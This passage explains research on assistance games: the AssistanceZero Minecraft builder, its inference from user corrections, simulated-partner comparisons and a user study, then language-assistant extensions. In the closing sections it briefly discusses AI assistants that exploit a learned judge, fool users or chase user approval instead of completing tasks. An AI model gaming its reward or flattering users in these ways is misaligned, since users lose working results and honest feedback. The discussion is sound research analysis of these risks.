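A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the house has the higher walls. Someone who wants the higher walls breaks a top block only by accident, 1% of the time, while someone who wants the lower walls breaks one 30% of the time. When the person breaks a block, the odds of the higher walls fall from 9:1 to 0.3:1, so their probability falls to 23%. The expected value of breaking each remaining block in the top row rises from −0.8 to 0.54 points.

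The correction works because it is strong evidence. In the block task with two shapes, a side block could at most double the odds of the wide shape. Here, breaking a correct block loses a point, so people who want the higher walls rarely do it, and one removal changes the odds by a factor of 30. The assistant also has to be uncertain enough beforehand. If it had given the higher walls a probability of 99.9%, that probability would still be 97% after the first removal, and the assistant would have a reason to put the block back. The person would have to break three blocks to bring the probability below 50%.

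One removal affects the whole row because the network has learned from the training houses that walls are usually level. It outputs a separate probability for each position, but it calculates them all from the same history, so evidence about one block can change its predictions for the others. This generalisation can be wrong. If the person had broken the block to make a gap for a battlement, the assistant would have started removing blocks that belonged there.

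The design also helps prevent the loop from shared control, in which the robot counted its own pull on the arm as evidence of the person's goal. The network's input includes which player last placed or broke a block at each position, so the assistant can tell its own wall from one the person built. When the search scores the assistant's next move, it uses the belief from before that move, because the move reveals nothing new about the house. It updates the belief only when it scores the person's response.

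### Choosing a simulated person

How much weight the assistant gives a removal depends on what it has learned about people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people of three kinds. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO one approximates the noisily rational person assumed in most of the earlier cases. Three others imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper. The last three used piKL, which starts from the imitation model's predictions and searches for actions that earn more reward.

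The table gives results for the two reward-based models and for the imitation and piKL models that used all 18 sessions. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts real people's actions, so lower is better:

| Simulated person | Cross entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
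| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If these scores use natural logarithms, the imitation model typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action a person took, and the PPO model assigned it about 1 in 200,000. The paper doesn't include this conversion. The reward-based models built far faster than people. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model predicted actions almost as well and worked at about a human pace.

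The researchers then trained one assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst. The most accurate predictor of people's actions was therefore not the best training partner, much as Milli and Dragan found that better predictions didn't lead to better inferences about rewards. But this ranking comes from simulated partners, and only the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table later worked with real people.

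### Tests with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one trained by imitation in two stages, similar to the early training of a language model. The second assistant first learned to predict a simulated person's actions from 10,000 building sessions, without seeing the plans. It then learned to copy the human helper from the recorded sessions. With the piKL model as the simulated person, the imitation-trained assistant reduced the number of actions only from 245 to 241 and built about 3% of the house. The AssistanceZero assistant reduced them to 179 and built 26%.

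Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then alone, with each of the two assistants and with an experienced Minecraft player. The order of the last four rounds varied between participants, because people get faster at building the same house. None of the helpers had seen the houses before, and nobody told the participants how the helpers differed. Participants rated how helpful each one was on a 5-point scale:

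| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections, and said the imitation-trained assistant didn't help at all.

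The result shows that a robot can act usefully on a belief about a very large number of goals, even with people it did not train with. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than imitation in general. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of a human helper to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps in simulation (calculated from the training settings). More recordings of expert help might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also didn't test full RLHF, partly because people would find it hard to judge single actions, more than half of which are usually movements.

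### Familiar houses and cheap mistakes

The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. People had built them in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger ones. A person who wanted a sculpture or a maze would be a harder test. The network gives every kind of block some probability at every position, so it never rules out a plan. This gives only limited protection, because an assistant that was 99.9% sure of the higher walls would also need several corrections.

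Mistakes in the game also have little lasting effect on the score. A wrong block loses 1 point, and removing it earns the point back. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a mistake fixed ten steps later loses only about 0.4 points overall (not a figure from the paper). The shared reward has no extra penalty if the person has to fix the mistake. Building first and waiting for a correction is a reasonable strategy under these rules, but not for a robot that might break a vase or delete the only copy of a file.

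The assistant also needs the person to correct its mistakes. If it trained with a simulated person who soon removes wrong blocks, it may learn to treat an untouched wall as approved. Like the partner who deferred to the search robot, a polite or inattentive person might leave up a wall they don't want. The study didn't test this directly, and its participants were likely to notice mistakes because a transparent blueprint showed them exactly what to build.

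AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best plan. For games that two players repeat many times, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that efficient learning algorithms can approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair of policies. Guaranteeing a larger fraction in every such game is computationally intractable. Real tasks may be easier than the worst case, and building the houses seems to have been.

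### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language assistants in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the assistant wouldn't know the task at the start, it would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since its reward would depend on completing the task and not on the user's opinion. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The judge would still be a learned reward, so heavy optimisation could exploit its errors.

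The company Gensyn has released two early prototypes based on assistance games. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup, and its *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a programming assistant in which a fixed language model writes code and a second model learns when and how to help. According to Gensyn's guide, *Using CodeAssist*, the second model gets a reward when the user leaves its code untouched and a harsh penalty when the user deletes it immediately. The guide warns that deleting everything will teach the assistant to stop acting, which also happened to the PPO assistant in Minecraft. The assistant that built the walls too high could use a removal as evidence of what the person wanted instead. The CodeAssist announcement contains no measured results, and Gensyn no longer maintains either prototype.

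Other researchers have given language assistants an explicit belief about the user's goal without retraining them. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, point out that assistance games usually assume one fixed goal from a known set. But a person shopping for a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy. Their method keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, and a language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and judges which of two sets of goals fits the conversation better. In tests on shopping, household tasks and programming, the method followed users' intentions better than assistants that didn't track goals.

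Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use such a belief to decide whether an assistant should ask a question. They say that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in natural language. Their assistant, REVOIR, simulates the answers a user might give, estimates how much each would improve its next action and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if that makes asking better than acting immediately. If the user can correct it afterwards, REVOIR counts the correction as information too, so it asks less often.

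In a test on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other simulated users. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

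*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the training part of the proposal. The researchers trained a language assistant with reinforcement learning in whole conversations with simulated users, and all the trained versions did better than the original. But the reward was the average rating over the conversation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a judge to check the result against the hidden task. Training on ratings brings back the incentive to please the user instead of completing the task.

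The simulated users are a further source of error, as the simulated builders were in Minecraft. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users against 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback than the real people, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. An assistant trained with such users might learn to treat a poor answer as acceptable, and real users would then have to correct it more often than the simulated ones did.
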